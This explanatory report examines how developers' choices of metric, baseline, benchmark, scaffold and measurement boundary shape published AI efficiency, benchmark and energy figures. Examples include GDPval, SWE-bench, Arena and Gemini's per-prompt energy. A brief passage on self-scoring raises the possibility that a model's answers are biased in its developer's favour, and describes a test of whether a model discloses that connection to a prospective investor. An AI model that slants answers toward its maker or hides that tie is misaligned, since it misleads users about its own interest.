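# Can AI efficiency reports be trusted when the developer or the system defines the metric?

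## What an efficiency report claims and who gains from it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often publish figures for the working hours, money, electricity, computing power or staff that those systems save. An efficiency report is a published claim of this kind, usually a ratio such as "five times faster" or "30% cheaper". In many cases the developer (the company or group that built the system) chose what to measure, ran the measurement and released the result. Customers rely on such figures when they decide what to buy, and investors when they decide what a company is worth, but few of them could repeat the measurement.

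In September 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems) built from office work in 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presented it as a way to track how well models do economically valuable work. In the results, the best models could do the tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported this figure with the caveat that it counts only the model's running time and the price of using it. In *GDPval*, the research paper behind the announcement, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) also calculated the gain when an expert has to check the model's output and redo whatever fails. For GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, including this work reduces the gain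 from 90 times to between 1.12 and 1.39 times, though the arithmetic behind both figures is correct.

### The parts of a report

An efficiency report has six parts, and a change in any of them can change the number.

The *task* is the work that somebody measured. GDPval's speed figures come from 220 tasks, which experienced professionals based on their own jobs and wrote with full instructions. Real assignments are often vaguer, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average.

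The *baseline* is what the AI result is compared with, usually the time the same work would take without AI. GDPval's baseline is 404 minutes per task, the average of the times experts reported, which other professionals then checked. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which relates the economic value of AI work to the energy it uses, has one baseline for an expert working without AI and another for an expert who already uses it. It treats the first as the main baseline because it does not depend on which AI tool the expert has. For an office whose staff already use AI, the second is closer to the real choice.

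The *measure* is the quantity in the ratio, such as minutes, dollars, kilowatt-hours or finished tasks. The *measurement boundary* separates what the figure counts from what it leaves out, for instance checking, waiting or failed attempts. The *scorer* decides whether the work is good enough. In GDPval, professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models, and each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also trained an AI judge, a language model that grades work, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. The *publisher* decides which of the resulting numbers to print and how prominently.

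### Time saving and speedup

The same result can appear as a time saving or as a speedup. Time saving is the share of the baseline time that AI removes. Speedup is how many times faster the work goes:

$$\text{time saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{time with AI}}{\text{time without AI}}, \qquad \text{speedup} = \frac{\text{time without AI}}{\text{time with AI}} = \frac{1}{1 - \text{time saving}}$$

An 80% time saving leaves a fifth of the original time, which is a 5x speedup. A 90% saving is a 10x speedup. Going from 80% to 90% therefore doubles the speedup, but saves only one more hour on a ten-hour job. This makes a large saving look more impressive when the publisher reports it as a speedup.

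Averaging can make a saving look like a slowdown. Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour task to five hours and stretches a one-hour task to two. Total hours fall from 11 to 7, a saving of 36%. But the ratios of new time to old are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, an apparent slowdown of 25%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that such summaries of the same data can disagree even on the direction of the effect, and recommends comparing totals because a manager wants to know how many hours were saved.

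### One week, four correct answers

A hypothetical week shows how much the choice of boundary and baseline can change the result. A team has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. It uses AI on four of them, and each of those now takes one hour in the tool and one hour of checking.

| What the figure counts | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
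| The four AI tasks, time in the tool only | 16 | 4 | 4x | 75% |
| The four AI tasks, with checking | 16 | 8 | 2x | 50% |
| The whole week | 40 | 32 | 1.25x | 20% |
| The whole week, if the team would have skipped one AI task without AI | 36 | 32 | 1.125x | 11% |

All four speedups are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The 4x figure compares the tool's one hour with the four hours a person takes. Someone deciding whether to use AI on this sort of task needs the 2x figure, and whoever pays for the week's work needs the 1.25x figure.

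The last row reflects the fact that people often use AI for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. Such a job has a baseline of zero hours, so the team gets back four hours instead of eight. It also gets a tenth piece of work, which may be worth a lot or very little. The worth of that work is a matter of value gain (how much more useful work comes out), not speed. This distinction matters again when people answer surveys about how much AI helps them.

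A faster tool would not change the weekly figure much. If the tool became instant, the checking and the other six tasks would still take 28 hours, so the speedup for the week would be 40/28, or about 1.43x.

Checking is also the easiest step to skip. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use AI to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, a speedup of 2.6x. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six minutes, a speedup of 15x, but both errors remain in the brief. Somebody will spend time on those errors later, but the speedup figure doesn't include that time.

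GDPval's figures come apart in the same way. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task against the expert's 404, which gives the 90x. Review took 109 minutes, however, and graders preferred the model's work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes

$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes},$$

and 404/360 is 1.12. (The 1.39x assumes that the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.) The wider boundary even reverses the order of the models. GPT-4o, which is older and weaker, scores 327x on model time alone because it answers so quickly. Once an expert checks and redoes its work it scores 0.87x, which is slower than using no AI at all.

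The 1.12x is probably too low, since a flawed draft rarely needs a complete redo. Lijo varies the repair time from zero to that of a full redo and gets a range of 1.12x to 3.56x. A better model than GPT-5 could barely raise the top of that range, because if somebody spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, even an instant and flawless model would reach only 404/109, or 3.7x. Newer models can move the figure up within the range, but approaching 100x would require much faster review, or none.

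### Three conflicts of interest

A publisher can often choose among several correct numbers, so it matters who gains from the choice. A conflict of interest arises when the party that measures or reports gains from a particular result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) divides evaluators' conflicts into financial, political and ideological, and recommends disclosure and recusal (stepping aside) for the financial kind. A developer that reports on its own product can disclose its interest but can't realistically step aside.

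**The developer picks the metric.** In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), Sarah Friar proposes that customers judge AI by "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". She sensibly suggests dividing the full cost of the work, including employee time, human review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks that met the quality bar. Friar reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5, a model from its rival Anthropic, by 72.7% to 69.9% on one coding benchmark at an estimated cost 36.2% lower. But that estimate falls short of her own standard because it includes only the price of running the models, not review or rework. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists selective reporting, or choosing which results to show, among the practices that current norms often permit.

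**The developer runs the test.** A test run by a developer can still favor a competitor. In OpenAI's GDPval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of GPT-5, and graders rated 47.6% of Claude's work as good as the expert's or better. But outside checks are uncommon. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and found that eight included any third-party evaluation. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) treats self-evaluation as a potential conflict of interest and proposes having an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submitted results.

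**The AI system scores itself.** A model grades its own output or estimates its own savings. The company that trained the model has the financial interest, and training may have biased the model's answers in that company's favour. In a related test from *Value Leakage* (2026), a user who is considering investing in the company asks its model how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. An AI judge then checks whether the answer mentions the model's connection to the company.

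A conflict of interest is a reason to check for bias but does not prove it. *SemVerBench* (2026), a benchmark on the rules for software version numbers, took many of its questions from language models, so it tested whether models did better on questions from their own maker's models. None had a statistically significant advantage, and Google's Gemini did significantly worse on questions from Google's models (70.0% correct, against 83.9% on those from other makers' models). With only 60 questions per model from its own maker's models, though, the test could easily miss a modest bias. GPT-4.1 scored ten points higher on such questions, and the difference was still not significant.

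### Why a developer may want a low number

Readers can reasonably discount a developer's figures in sales material and investor pitches, where high numbers bring in money, but this habit fails where a high number triggers obligations. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk, and that the Act places extra duties on their developers. Anthropic's own safety policy also has capability thresholds.

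If a rule required extra safeguards for any tool that doubles a team's speed, the developer of the tool in the invented week could advertise 4x and report 1.25x to the regulator. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who discounted both would make the second less accurate.

### What developers and outsiders publish

Reuel and colleagues also counted which topics appear in first-party evaluations, done by the developer, and in third-party evaluations, done by an independent body. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which were entirely third-party. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation. The list omits time saved but includes environmental impact and financial cost, which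 are common subjects of efficiency reports.

Annotators scored each source's coverage of each topic from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no coverage, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result in context. Two annotators independently scored each of 390 items and gave the same score on 85% of them. First-party reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

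That gap looks bigger than it is. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on these topics, so an outside evaluator who didn't cover privacy was left out of the privacy average. A developer's release report scored 0 for every topic it skipped, and about two thirds of the possible entries were blank. The study's quarterly averages and its count of blanks imply that release reports scored roughly 1.7 on the topics they covered, still well below 2.64. The scores also measure detail rather than accuracy, and the study discloses that some of its co-authors had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

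Outside sources do not help much when the developer holds the data. On financial cost, they averaged only 1.0 for models from Google, Anthropic and Alibaba.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, five of them at for-profit companies. One of the five said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Interviewees also gave more innocent reasons, saying that many of these topics lack good methods and that there are too few staff to develop them. The interviews illustrate these motives but can't show how common each one is, because the researchers spoke to only ten people and found them largely through their own contacts.

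In a larger count, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party, often an outsider rather than the developer. Where both had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the outsiders' entries contained only 16.6% of them. Agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, are the closest to the work that efficiency reports describe. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the pairings on these benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

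## How the choice of benchmark and settings shapes a developer's results

Developers' published scores can hold up when someone else reruns the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared published results for eight leading models with its own runs of GPQA Diamond and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. The benchmark has 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, designed so that a non-expert with a search engine couldn't answer them.

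| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
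| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The standard error is the typical size of chance variation in a score, and z is the gap measured in standard errors:

$$z = \frac{\text{published score} - \text{rerun score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

For GPT-5 this gives (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or 0.55. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and no model in the table has a z beyond 1 in either direction. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its row uses a third party's figure that the company endorsed. For the other seven models, the published scores average 1.1 points higher than the reruns, which is small enough to be noise.

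The comparison rules out gross exaggeration on this test, but it could easily miss inflation of a few points. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap has to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Even if the true inflation were exactly that large, chance would put the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the inflation would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6 to 9 points. The top three published scores in the table are within 1.8 points of one another, so a company could inflate its score enough to change the ranking without being detected.

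Epoch AI also tested only one model per company, generally the best one it had run, and treated its own result as the true value. GPQA gives a developer few ways to influence the score, since the questions and the four possible answers are fixed. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and the randomness setting for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, differences that were not significant either. Developers have far more ways to influence scores on tests of longer, more realistic work.

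### Choosing which benchmarks to show

Western developers highlighted GPQA Diamond more than any other benchmark in 2025, so outsiders are also likely to check it. Most benchmarks get much less attention. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers named in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular overall, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most common in 24.5%. Two companies' announcements may therefore have few benchmarks in common.

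Some of this variation has an innocent explanation. The sample includes models that produce images, audio and video, and a speech benchmark would be irrelevant in the announcement of an image model. The researchers also left out the longer technical documents in which developers often publish further results.

During the year, the share of announcements that included tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning fell, while the share that included tests of agentic work rose. A developer has good reason to retire a test once every model gets a nearly perfect score, because buyers can no longer use it to compare models. But dropping tests on which it trailed competitors would produce the same shift, and readers would need the developer's unpublished results to know which had happened.

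Developers also choose how to categorize a benchmark. LiveCodeBench was built to measure coding ability and consists of programming problems, but developers presented it as a coding benchmark in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or agent skills. Baack and colleagues found that xAI, the developer of Grok, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", a heading under which a reader might reasonably expect a measurement of cost.

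Developers created 36 of the 231 benchmarks, wholly or partly, and then reported their own models' scores on them. OpenAI accounted for ten of these. A developer that creates a benchmark decides which kinds of work count, though the benchmark doesn't necessarily favour its own model. Claude, for example, ranked first on OpenAI's GDPval. Slightly more than half of the 36 benchmarks date from 2025, but *Unsteady Metrics* covers only one year, so it can't establish a long-term trend.

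### When a developer withdraws a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 and dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its models, did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Many of the hidden tests required a detail that was not in the description, such as a particular function name.

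That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved from the description alone, a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks or their solutions could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. Some models had such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning used release notes from a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, so they had seen part of the benchmark during training.

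The audit examined problems that a model tended to fail, so it was well suited to finding flaws that lower scores. Flaws that let wrong answers pass would mostly be in the problems it didn't examine.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the set. Any "cost per solved task" that a developer calculates from this benchmark counts those broken tasks as solved.

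OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against a test it had built and another it had endorsed. But readers now have a harder time following the company's progress, because its results over time are spread across several tests, and a score on one is a poor guide to a score on the next.

### One benchmark, many settings

Two companies can also report scores on the same benchmark after running different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI's own runs use 484. Problems are usually left out for technical reasons, such as needing network access or old software that won't install. Leaving them out often makes little difference to the score. On a public leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% instead of 59.9% without the 16 problems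 that Epoch AI excludes.

Two settings appear to have raised the reported score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's product page, *The best AI for developers*, gave the score as 70.3% with no further detail. Its release announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, called the result state of the art and referred readers to an appendix for the setup. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports that the model scored 63.7% on the 489-problem subset in an ordinary run, and 70.3% when it made parallel attempts and a ranking step picked among them. The newsletter Towards AI gives 62.3% for the plain model. Both lower figures are consistent with about 311 solved problems, out of 489 in one case and 500 in the other. If so, the smaller set added 1.4 points, and the extra attempts and ranking added 6.6.

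Extra attempts raise the cost of each solved problem. Suppose one attempt costs $1 and the higher score needs ten attempts per problem (both numbers are invented). A customer who runs the model once per problem pays $1/0.637, or $1.57, for each problem solved. At the higher score, the customer pays $10/0.703, or $14.22. An advertisement that combined the 70.3% score with the $1 price would be misleading, because that score requires $10 of attempts per problem.

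Differences in settings also make it hard to compare companies' results. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news item on the Claude release, lists GPQA scores of 84.8% for Claude using parallel attempts, 84.6% for Grok 3 after a majority vote over 64 tries, and 79.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. A buyer can't tell from these scores which model would do best with a single try.

The biggest differences often come from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and feeds back the results of its actions. The table lists some measured effects.

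| What changed | Benchmark and model | Difference in score (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | up to 11 | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15 | Epoch AI |
| Programming interface used to reach the model | tau-bench, MiniMax | 23 | MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI |
| Computing resources, from strict limits to none | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude | 6 | Anthropic |
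| Five times the memory | SWE-bench | 1.54 | Anthropic |

The last two rows come from *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model on the same tasks under six different limits on computing resources. With strict limits, 5.8% of the runs failed because of the infrastructure, often when a brief spike in memory use shut the task down. Tripling the allowance prevented most of these crashes and barely changed the score. Raising the limits further made the test easier, because the model could then solve tasks by methods that had not been possible before, such as installing large software packages.

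Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic coding tests unless the setups are known to match. In Sarah Friar's scorecard for OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 2.8 points. If the two models ran under different conditions, that lead alone wouldn't show which is better at coding.

Running every model in one standard scaffold makes results easier to compare, but they may not reflect the product customers use, because developers tune models to work with particular tools and sell the combination. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial product for measuring the most AI can do. Outsiders' scaffolds also influence results. When Epoch AI upgraded its own in February 2026, together with the test environment and the limits on text length, scores rose significantly. Whoever runs the test, a customer who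 wants to know what a tool will save needs results for the configuration they would buy.

### Reporting the best of many tries

A developer can also run a fair test many times and publish only the best result. The best-documented dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses a statistical model to turn the votes into scores, and its leaderboard is very influential in the industry.

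In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. They found that Arena let companies test unreleased versions under false names, see the scores, and choose which version to publish. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when versions on Arena's separate image leaderboard were included.

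Picking the highest score inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose each of $N$ versions has the same true level $\mu$, and each measured score differs from it by random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best score is

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma\, e_N, \qquad e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx,$$

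where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The multiplier $e_N$ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, and 2.00 for 27. The best of 27 equally good versions therefore scores about two standard deviations of noise above their true level.

The number of points gained this way depends on how noisy the scores are. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11, and the best of 27 would gain about 21 points. On Arena's scale, a lead of that size means winning about 53% of the votes against an equal model. Even this slight advantage can change a model's rank, since four other models sat between the two identical copies.

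Arena replied that the margins of the two copies overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose among its scores can exploit noise. Arena's stronger reply is that the gain is small. By its own analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes add only about 11 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 and a gain of about 10 points for 27 versions. Arena also objected that the much larger gains in the researchers' simulation depend on a spread the researchers chose. The simulation is a weak part of the case anyway, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

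The two sides also disagree about what private testing is for. Versions of a model usually differ in quality, and Arena argues that helping a company find its best one is a proper use of a benchmark. Customers do benefit from the part of the score gain that comes from picking a better version. The part that comes from luck should fade gradually as new users vote on the released model, so it is largest when the launch announcement goes out. If Arena simply pooled 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an 11-point bias would shrink only to 6.6 points.

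Both parties had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena was defending its own product and denied any favouritism. It said that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In 2025 it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena applies a "preliminary" mark to any released model that it first tested anonymously, however many versions there were, but requires only "enough" fresh votes rather than a set number. Arena also keeps a public list of retired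 models and a log of changes to its method. Developers may still test several versions, withdraw them, and receive the results in private. The policy includes neither of the changes that Singh and colleagues had requested, which were to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three.

One Arena rule addresses a separate problem, which arose when Meta launched Llama 4. Meta's Maverick model reached second place with a version that the public could not get, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. A developer that wants an early listing must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will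 release, and Arena removes the model if that proves false.

The same arithmetic applies to time savings. Suppose a company tries its tool with 27 teams, the true saving is 20% in each, and chance moves each team's result by about 10 percentage points. The best team will show a saving of about 40%. A case study of that team would report a speedup of 1.67x instead of the true 1.25x, even though every measurement was accurate.

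### FrontierMath and the two scores for o3

Epoch AI, whose GPQA comparison found nothing wrong at OpenAI, has received funding from OpenAI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI presented o3 and said the model had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported during the dispute that followed. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that an AI company was funding the work.

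In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. The contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could publicly reveal OpenAI's involvement, and OpenAI gave it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

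Access to the solutions would have made cheating possible, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate. He added, in the statement The Decoder quoted, that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the set with withheld solutions.

Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3 to customers, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. The released model scored about 10%. To explain the 15-point gap from OpenAI's own result, Epoch AI, quoted by BusinessGhana, suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more computing per answer, or run a different set of problems (180 from an early edition, while Epoch AI used 290 from a later one). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the difference is about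 3.7 points for sets of those sizes.

The model had changed as well. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version to be cheaper and more useful in general. For an efficiency report, this matters more than the question of cheating, because combining the 25% from the December setup with the lower running cost of the product OpenAI later sold would give a ratio that neither version had achieved.

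OpenAI had published a lower figure in December alongside the higher one that drew the attention. BusinessGhana noted that the lower figure matched Epoch AI's later result.

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. Its data now carry a note, which Our World in Data reproduces, that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Had the note existed in December 2024, readers would have known to treat the 25% score with care. To predict the released model's score, they would also have needed to know which scaffold, computing budget and problems OpenAI used in its run.

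## What energy and cost figures count and leave out

Readers of an energy figure also need to know how the developer produced it, starting with which machines it counted. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, less than nine seconds of television (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called this the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company. When less of the energy use is counted, Google's own data give 0.10 Wh.

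### From 0.10 to 0.24 watt-hours

Many studies measure only the AI chips, and only while a test keeps them busy. To imitate such a study, Elsworth and colleagues counted the active chips in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The table shows how the figure grows from there.

| What the figure counts | Added (Wh) | Total (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips, most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 | 0.10 |
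| Active AI chips, all data centres | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory that run the chips | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Google measured Gemini's electricity use at the machines' power supplies over at least a day and divided it by the number of prompts. It counted the smaller models that sort and route prompts. It also counted idle machines, which Gemini needs to run reliably because they absorb surges in demand and replace machines that fail. It left out data storage, training, which it left to future work, and the user's device and internet connection, which it says it doesn't control.

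Google published a figure of 0.24 Wh, although it could have followed common practice and reported 0.10 Wh. Its choice of the higher figure is some evidence of good faith.

### What the median hides

To calculate Google's median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues found the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and counted up through the prompts until they reached half of the total. The published figure is the average for the model that served the middle prompt, not the middle value of individual prompts. The researchers chose a median because a few very demanding prompts can distort an average, by an amount that changes over time.

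The median energy per prompt is a sensible way to describe typical use, but a poor basis for estimating total use. Suppose a small model serves 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each, a medium one serves 30% at 1 Wh, and a large one serves 10% at 10 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh and the average is 1.44 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give a sixth of the true total.

AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) notes that the figure also excludes image and video prompts. Estimates for heavier use are much higher but rest on weaker evidence. Magyar Nemzet's *Mennyi vizet iszik a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) cites a compilation in which long answers and reasoning tasks use up to several tens of watt-hours. Fast Company Middle East's *Google did the math on AI’s energy footprint* mentions an estimate, made without internal data,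 of up to 40 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the prompt would still use about 17 times as much energy as Gemini's median prompt.

Energy per prompt is the wrong measure for agents, because an agent may call a model many times and still fail. Suppose an agent makes 150 calls per attempt at a job, each call uses 0.24 Wh, and half of the attempts succeed. Each attempt then uses 36 Wh, and each finished job takes 72 Wh on average, which is 300 times the per-call figure. Measuring per finished job can also reverse a ranking, as it did for GPT-4o's speed on GDPval.

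### Carbon and water

Mytton explains in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google metered its electricity use but calculated carbon emissions and water use from company-wide averages. The results therefore don't describe the impact of a prompt run in any particular place.

Carbon accounting has two common methods. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the grids that supply the data centres. Market-based accounting gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys, even if its machines draw on a grid that burns coal or gas. Google's averages for 2024 were 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by location and 94 grams after credit for its purchases. For the median prompt:

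$$0.00024 \text{ kWh} \times 94 \approx 0.023 \text{ g}, \qquad 0.00024 \text{ kWh} \times 345 \approx 0.083 \text{ g}$$

Google published the market-based total of 0.03 g, but the location-based total would be about 0.09 g. Both totals include about 0.010 g from manufacturing the hardware.

TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* objected that Google gave only the market-based result. Elsworth and colleagues cite the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, and print both averages, so a reader can do the conversion above, though few readers of a headline about 0.03 grams will. The market-based figure is useful for judging Google's electricity purchasing, while the location-based one is closer to what the local power stations emitted.

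The objection about water is stronger. Google reported using 0.26 millilitres (mL), or five drops. It multiplied the energy its machines use, excluding overhead, by its data centres' average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, which gives about 0.25 mL from the rounded figures. This covers only direct use, mainly water that evaporates while cooling the machines. It leaves out the water that power stations use for cooling and steam, and TechRadar says such indirect use makes up most of AI's water consumption. The Verge's Justine Calma reported that experts considered Google's claims misleading.

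Google's general rule was to count what it controls. It doesn't control power stations, but it still counted their carbon emissions, along with those from making its chips. Its water figure covers only water used at the data centre. Elsworth and colleagues nonetheless compare their five drops of water with an estimate of 45 mL from the French developer Mistral AI, which used a wider boundary.

### Checking the 33-fold improvement

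Google also said that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. Multiplied together, these give about 32, close to the reported total. The claim implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. That starting point is high compared with a well-known outside estimate from 2023, which put a GPT-3.5 prompt at about 3 Wh.

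Outsiders can't check the energy figures because Google's meter readings, prompt counts and averages for each model are internal. They also can't tell how much of the fall in the median came from moving prompts to smaller models. Suppose one model uses 8 Wh per prompt and another uses 0.24 Wh, and the smaller model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%. The median falls 33-fold, but average energy per prompt falls by only 17%, and neither model has become more efficient. Nothing shows that this happened at Google, but its list of improvements includes smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. To rule out a large effect, readers would need each model's share of prompts in both months.

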